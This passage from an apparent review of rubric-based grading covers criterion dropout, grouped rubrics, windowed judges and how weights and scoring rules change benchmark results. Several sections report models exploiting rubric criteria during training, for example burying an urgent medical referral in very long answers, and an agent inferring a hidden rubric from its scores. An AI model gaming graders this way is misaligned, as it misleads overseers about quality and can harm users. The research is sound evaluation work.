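In every case, at least one dropout rate beat the full rubric, but each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In a wider test in medicine with the largest model, rates from 20% to 50% did at least as well as the full rubric, while 60% did slightly worse.

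Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5 and then fell 21.5 points with the full rubric, and peaked at 69.8 and then fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric training at its peak would have produced a better model than either run had by the end. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford the stronger judge needed to detect the peak.

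Removing criteria at random also works less well when criteria overlap. If two cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further for every model size in both subjects. Another method, which gives extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, did worse than the ordinary rubric (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine), possibly because these included the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

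Dropping criteria from a rubric doesn't add any that its writer forgot. Claude graded the answers using the test sets' rubrics, so these results don't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer those answers.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed emergency referral with easy, unrequested advice. The study trained Qwen3-4B on machine-written medical rubrics and used HealthBench to measure *coverage*, the score on the detailed criteria for each case, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

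Training on the usual summed rubric score raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

The proposed remedy, *ProRubric*, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For an urgent medical question, these might cover ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and deciding where the patient should go next. A group's weight counts towards the score only if all its criteria are met. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and gets no credit if that clause applies. The model rewrites each group as one description, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

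| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole list of criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But asking the judge for a single score on the whole list worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. Requiring every criterion in a group to hold therefore seems less important than ensuring that no criterion earns points by itself.

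Regrouping the criteria recovered a third of the loss, which shows that the way scores are summed matters even when the criteria stay the same. This complicates Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important faults. Such omissions probably still account for some of the remaining loss, since no criterion in the training rubrics forbade burying urgent advice.

No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to its original level. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. That method lowered the model's score on a test of difficult science questions by 5.1 points, but it looks like the better choice for medical advice alone.

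The study also found a way to detect the problem before training. Its researchers made small edits to 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how each reward changed, in points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

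A harmless paraphrase changed either reward by about one point, so by that standard the missing advice hardly affected the weighted sum. This is the control-submission test from the previous section, using small edits instead of whole submissions, and it takes far less compute than a training run.

An overall judge would have been a less reliable check. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%. In science, where appropriateness had also fallen, one preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and the other in only 1.2%.

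### Learning a hidden rubric from its scores

An agent can also learn what a rubric rewards without training, if it sees enough scores. In June 2026, Fulcrum Research published *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which agents tried to satisfy a hidden rubric for poems. The agent writes instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which then writes poems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores each one. The agent sees the scores but not the rubric, and each score uses up part of a fixed budget.

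They measure success on new topics, relative to a writer with no guidance and one that can see the rubric:

progress = (agent's score − score with no guidance) ÷ (score with the rubric visible − score with no guidance)

Across five rubrics, agents generally did better with more scores to learn from, although Claude Fable 5 stopped improving at the largest budget. In one run with a budget of 1,000 scores, Fable 5 worked on the hardest rubric, modelled on the poet Milton. It first compared broad styles and found that high Romantic verse scored 4.1 and free verse 3.0. It then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, combined them and tested which ones mattered. Its final instructions scored 6.19 and closed 91% of the gap.

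Keeping a rubric secret therefore offers little protection if an agent can submit work repeatedly and see the results. PaperBench grades only the finished submission, so its agents don't see their scores while they work. Fulcrum's rubrics also gave partial credit for each feature, which let the agent confirm its guesses one at a time and revealed much more than a single pass-or-fail verdict would have.

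### Judges that prefer machine-written text

Mahmoud and colleagues needed judges without a rubric to detect that the trained model's answers had become worse, but such judges can have the same bias as a rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section from each of a set of good research papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric that a model had written for each paper, the replacement scored higher every time.

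This is a mistake only if the original sections were better, which Li and colleagues assume because experts wrote them. *LitReview Arena* (2026) offers some support from a related task. Experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while a model judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490.

The rubrics in Meta's study again used presence criteria, listing the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded a "mini-paper" inside every section and penalised authors for deliberately leaving details for elsewhere. The overall judges probably missed the problem because both versions were about the same length. In the medical study, the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's, which is much easier to notice than a poor choice of what to include.

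To correct the rubrics, Li and colleagues used the experts' sections as examples of good work. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the experts' sections would outscore the machine's. They used 52 sections from 13 papers and kept five of the papers for checking. On those five, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the machine's favour to 2.76 in the experts' favour. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection, economy and attention to the section's purpose.

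A rubric made this way could end up detecting signs of human authorship unrelated to quality. The team told the revising model to avoid "superficial tells", but only readers can check whether it did. After training Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics, the researchers compared sections from the trained and untrained models in a blind test on their own papers, and preferred the trained model's by 16 to 2. This is encouraging, but the test was small, the judges had developed the method, and they did not compare the trained model's sections with human ones.

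Results on other kinds of writing varied. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about Meta's September blog post first describing this work, reports scores on a scale where human writing scores 10. Training raised the model's score for stories from 2.8 to 8.2, and blind readers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 19 to 1. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, which Meta attributed partly to the limits of the judge used in training.

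## How the rubrics differ in form, and what each choice does to the score

In the medical training study, regrouping the same criteria changed what the model learned. A rubric's form also affects measurement, so two benchmarks can give the same run very different scores even if their writers agree on what good work is.

In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) classifies rubrics for agents along four axes: what the judge examines (evaluation surface), how it checks (verification mechanism), how verdicts become a score (scoring semantics) and where the criteria come from (criterion origin). The table follows that order. It adds *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), in which agents order food, book restaurants and arrange travel for a simulated user. It leaves out RuVerBench, which scores judges instead of agent runs.

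| Benchmark | What the judge examines | How it checks | How verdicts become a score | Where the criteria come from, and number per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Code, documentation, logs or results, depending on the criterion | One criterion at a time; pass or fail | Weights within each branch; weighted average up the tree | Engineers and an author of each paper; 69 to 1,963 |
| ResearchRubrics | The finished report | One criterion at a time; three verdicts, or two | Weights from −5 to +5; weighted sum divided by the positive weights | People with a science or engineering background; 20 to 43 |
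| BankerToolBench | The original files | An agent opens files and runs code; pass or fail | Weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10; weighted percentage | Bankers, with templates and model drafts; about 150 |
| OctoBench | The trajectory, with very long messages shortened | Three judge models, averaged; pass or fail | No weights; share met, and all-or-nothing | Model drafts that people reviewed; about 33 |
| Agent-ValueBench | The full trajectory | 0, 1 or 2 points | A separate weighted share for each of two values | Model drafts that psychologists reviewed; two lists |
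| Odysseys | Every action and screenshot | One criterion at a time; yes or no | No weights; share met, and all-or-nothing | Mostly model drafts that an author checked; about 6 |
| Claw-Eval | Trajectories, service logs, snapshots and files | Programs for some criteria, a judge for the rest | 0 to 100; a forbidden action reduces it to 0 | The research team; about 7 |
| VitaBench | The trajectory, in overlapping windows | One window at a time; yes or no | No weights; all-or-nothing | The research team, by hand |

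### What the judge examines

A score covers only the part of the work that the judge examines. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of an agent that revises a document. If the judge reads only the rewritten passage, the score is weak evidence of whether the whole draft is still coherent.

How evidence is presented to the judge also affects the score. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat this presentation as part of the grading instrument, because recalculating the workbooks before grading removed a third of the wrong passes under their rubrics. The judge also needs a rule for weighing conflicting evidence. Dong and colleagues tell theirs to give most weight to changes in the simulated workplace and tool outputs, then to the agent's tool calls, and least to its written reasoning. An agent that promises to keep records private and then sends them to everyone should therefore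 get no credit for the promise.

### Reading a long run in windows

VitaBench's conversations last roughly 50 to 100 turns, which can be more than a judge handles well in one reading. Its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore works in stages:

1. Software cuts the run into windows of equal length, each of which shares a few turns with the next.
2. The judge reads one window, notes any information relevant to the criteria and marks the criteria that the agent has met.
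3. The notes and marks carry over to the next window. A criterion that the judge has marked as met stays met.
4. The run succeeds only if every criterion has a mark at the end.

The Meituan team compared this method with three others on runs by GLM-4.5, using human verdicts as the standard:

| Method | Runs passed by the judge | Accuracy on whole runs | Accuracy on criteria | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
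| Windows and criteria | 20% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Whole run at once, with criteria | 19% | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Windows, no criteria | 91% | 22% | | 0.018 |
| Whole run at once, no criteria | 82% | 32% | | 0.067 |

Without criteria, the judge passed almost everything, whereas WebJudge made the opposite mistake in Odysseys. VitaBench's tasks are especially hard to judge without criteria, because the agent can discover some requirements only by looking for them. For example, it may have to infer a user's dietary restrictions from past orders.

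Windows made a much smaller difference. They hardly changed accuracy on single criteria but halved the errors on whole runs. The figures for the windowed judge imply that it passed all the runs that people passed, about 15% of the total, plus another 5% that people failed, so all its errors on whole runs were wrong passes. These percentages are approximate, because the figures for the other methods don't quite fit the same 15%. Wrong passes are the kind of error to expect when marks are permanent, as they were for iOSWorld's single-step judge.

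The problem is greatest when the evidence for one criterion is spread over several windows. Suppose an agent orders lunch for ten people, one of whom has a nut allergy, on a budget of £150. Three things can go wrong:

- **Totals.** The agent spends £110 in turn 8 and £52 in turn 40. Each amount is within the budget, so the judge notices the overspend only if it wrote down the first amount.
- **Reversals.** The agent orders a safe dish in turn 12 and replaces it with peanut satay in turn 45. The criterion keeps the mark it earned in the early window.
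- **Prohibitions.** A window in which nobody orders nuts seems to satisfy "no nuts", although only the complete run can settle the question.

Overlapping windows help only when the evidence is close together. If each window has *w* turns and shares *s* of them with the next, two turns that are *d* apart always share a window when *d* is at most *s*, and never when *d* is *w* or more. In between, the chance that they share one is (*w* − *d*) ÷ (*w* − *s*). With windows of ten turns that share two, turns that are six apart appear together half the time. When no window contains both turns, the judge depends on its notes. It would be safer to leave criteria about totals and prohibitions open until the last window and let later evidence cancel a mark.

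### Three ways to score the same two runs

Two agents attempt the lunch task. Run A meets every requirement except keeping nuts out of the allergic colleague's meal. Run B keeps that meal nut-free but spends £12 too much and leaves out one person's drink.

| Criterion | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allergic colleague's meal contains no nuts | 3 | not met | met |
| The food arrives by 12:30 | 2 | met | met |
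| The order costs no more than £150 | 2 | met | not met |
| Everyone gets a drink | 2 | met | not met |
| The agent sends the receipt to accounts | 1 | met | met |

The order of the two runs depends on the rule:

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.7 | 0.6 | How much of the requested work did the agent do? |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | Did the agent do everything on the list? |
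| Weighted average, but 0 if the meal contains nuts | 0 | 0.6 | If the run is safe, how much of the work did the agent do? |

The weighted average puts the dangerous lunch first because it allows *compensation*, in which success on some criteria makes up for failure on others. Here, a drink for everyone and a lunch within budget together outweigh the allergy. Raising the allergy's weight from 3 to 5 would put Run B ahead, at 0.67 against 0.58. But the allergy would need a weight above 7, the sum of all the others, to guarantee that no combination of other successes could outweigh it.

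In a long rubric, missing one critical criterion can have little effect on the score. If BankerToolBench's 150 criteria had an average weight of 5, missing a critical criterion with a weight of 10 would lose only 1.3% of the available points. Lau and colleagues accept that even files scoring above 95 can be unfit to send to a client.

All-or-nothing scoring fails the run with the dangerous lunch, but it also fails Run B, so Run B doesn't come out ahead. It can never reverse the order that average scores give two runs at the same task, because a run that meets every criterion also has a perfect average. But it can reverse the order of two agents over several tasks. For example, an agent that scores 0.9 on each of two tasks has a higher average than one that scores 1 and 0.6 (0.9 against 0.8), but only the second agent completes a task.

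In OctoBench, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking nearly tied on the average share of criteria met, at 80.3% and 80.1%. But Kimi met every criterion on 13.0% of tasks, compared with 9.8% for MiniMax, and it led on this measure with each of the three judges.

All-or-nothing scoring suits VitaBench because a travel booking on the wrong date is no use to the customer, however good the hotel. The best agent in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, succeeded in 30.0% of its attempts at tasks that combined several services. It tried each task four times, succeeding at least once on 61% of the tasks but all four times on only 6%. If each attempt at every task had had the same independent 30% chance of success, those figures would have been about 76% and 1%, so some tasks must have been much easier for o3 than others. The 61% may matter to a user who can check the result and try again, but someone who relies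 on a single attempt every day should care more about the 6%.

Making one criterion mandatory is a compromise between the two rules, and several benchmarks do something similar. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking workflows, combines weights with mandatory criteria. In one task, the main answer has a weight of 0.4, so without the mandatory rule a run could get that answer wrong and still score 0.6. The judge in *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) scores each bank presentation out of 100 and gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether it would send the presentation to the client. Consistency and auditability count for only 20 of the 100 points, but a single contradiction between pages prevents a "yes". Reporting the two results separately shows how good the rest of the work was, which a score of 0 would hide.

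The choice of scoring rule can greatly change the reported result. GPT-5.4 averaged 58% in BankerToolBench, but its files met Lau and colleagues' threshold for acceptable work on only 16% of tasks, and met it in all three attempts on only 13%.

### Splitting a requirement changes its weight

Rubric writers often split requirements to make them easier for the judge to check, but splitting can distort the score. For *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests agents that build web pages, reviewers checked that none of the 2,596 criteria combined requirements that could fail separately.

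Suppose someone replaces "Everyone gets a drink" with ten criteria, one for each person, and gives each the original weight of 2. Drinks now account for 20 of 28 points, or 71% of the score instead of 20%. The allergy criterion's share falls from 30% to 11%. Run A scores 0.89 and Run B scores 0.86, so the dangerous lunch gets a high score.

The fix is to divide the original weight so that each person's drink is worth 0.2 points. Drinks then count for 20% again, but Run B now gets credit for the nine drinks it did order and rises from 0.6 to 0.78, while Run A stays at 0.7. Splitting a criterion introduces partial credit even when the weights are right, and here that alone reverses the order of the two runs.

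When a rubric has no weights, subjects with more criteria count for more of the score. Most of OctoBench's criteria concern formats, styles and policies, so those subjects dominate its average, whether or not anyone intended this.

PaperBench's tree of weights prevents this, and *MBABench-2.0* achieves a similar result by fixing the weight of each category. It has 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks. If a category counts for 10% and contains criteria with relative weights of 4, 4 and 2, these contribute 4%, 4% and 2% of the total. When the last criterion doesn't apply to a task, the other two contribute 5% each and the category still counts for 10%.

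Overlapping criteria distort the score in a less visible way. Suppose the lunch rubric gains a sixth criterion, "The agent respects the manager's limits", with a weight of 2. The budget is one of those limits, so Run B, which overspent by £12, now fails two criteria and loses 4 of 12 points instead of 2 of 10. Run A gets credit twice for staying within budget. Run A now scores 0.75 and Run B 0.5, and the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.25 although neither lunch has changed.

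The guidelines for *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of AI research agents, tell human writers to make each criterion independently verifiable and free of overlap. One way to check two criteria for overlap is to imagine a run that meets the first and fails the second, then a run that does the reverse. If neither run is possible, the criteria measure the same thing and one should be removed. If only one is possible, the broader criterion probably contains the narrower one. A writer who thinks a requirement, such as a budget, deserves 4 points should give it 4 points directly rather than through overlapping criteria.

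A single mistake can also make the agent fail several criteria that don't overlap. If the agent enters the wrong delivery address, the food may arrive late and the receipt may go to the wrong office. These are separate harms, so it may be fair to count both. But if the score is meant to measure how many mistakes the agent made, the rubric should penalise only the wrong address.

### Why a 70% on one rubric isn't a 70% on another

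A percentage score depends on which criteria the writers include. Suppose another manager adds three easy criteria to the original lunch rubric, each worth one point: the agent uses the right delivery address, replies in English and confirms the order. Both runs meet all three. Run A rises from 0.7 to 0.77 and Run B from 0.6 to 0.69, so the gap between them shrinks.

The lowest realistic score also varies between rubrics. An agent that orders no lunch would score 0.5 on the original rubric, because it serves no nuts and spends nothing. Run B's 0.6 is therefore only 0.1 better than ordering nothing. Making the allergy criterion compulsory wouldn't lower the 0.5, because an agent that orders nothing still passes that criterion.

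A rubric can also give credit to an empty answer if it counts the absence of a fault as a success. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) scores a finance benchmark this way, so an answer passes a "contradiction" criterion if it does *not* contradict the stated fact. With eight ordinary criteria and two contradiction criteria, an empty answer would score 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. Under ResearchRubrics' rule, the two faults would have negative weights, so an empty answer would score 0.

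Scores on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable. The finance benchmark's original scorer used a separate call for each criterion, while *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization* sends the whole checklist in one call. The same paper also uses three benchmarks that score each task as right or wrong. A score of 60% on one of those means the agent completed 60% of the tasks, but 60% on the finance benchmark could mean it completed none and met 60% of the criteria on each.

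Claw-Eval scores vary in a similar way. Its leaderboard counts successes that an agent repeats in three independent trials. *Reward Engine* (2026) uses 104 versions of Claw-Eval's tasks with a different judge, and passes a run that scores at least 75 out of 100.

Scores are safest to compare when the agents attempted the same tasks and were graded with the same rubric, judge and scoring rule. Lau and colleagues recommend their weighted score for comparing models but say it is hard to interpret on its own. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could reflect dangerous gaps in the essentials or only a lack of polish.

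A published score therefore needs some explanation. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* asks benchmark developers to list every grading instrument and what it inspects, and to explain how each criterion follows from the work that the task requires. Steunebrink wants benchmarks to produce diagnostic results as well as an average. For the lunch test, a useful statement might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
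|---|---|
| Evidence | The judge received the final order, the receipt and the full conversation |
| Checking | A program checked the cost; a named model judged the other criteria one at a time |
| Judge's errors | Compared with people, it passed 6% of unmet criteria and failed 3% of met ones |
| Scoring | Weighted average of five criteria, with the weights listed; nuts in the allergic colleague's meal reduce the score to 0 |
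| Origin of the criteria | The office manager wrote them before seeing any runs, and a colleague reviewed them |
| Reference points | Ordering nothing scores 0.5; the manager's own order scores 1 |
| Results | Average score, share of runs with a safe meal and share that met every criterion, over four attempts per task |

The reference points are among the easiest items to add, and in this case they would immediately show the manager that the rubric is missing a criterion that requires the agent to order a meal for everyone.
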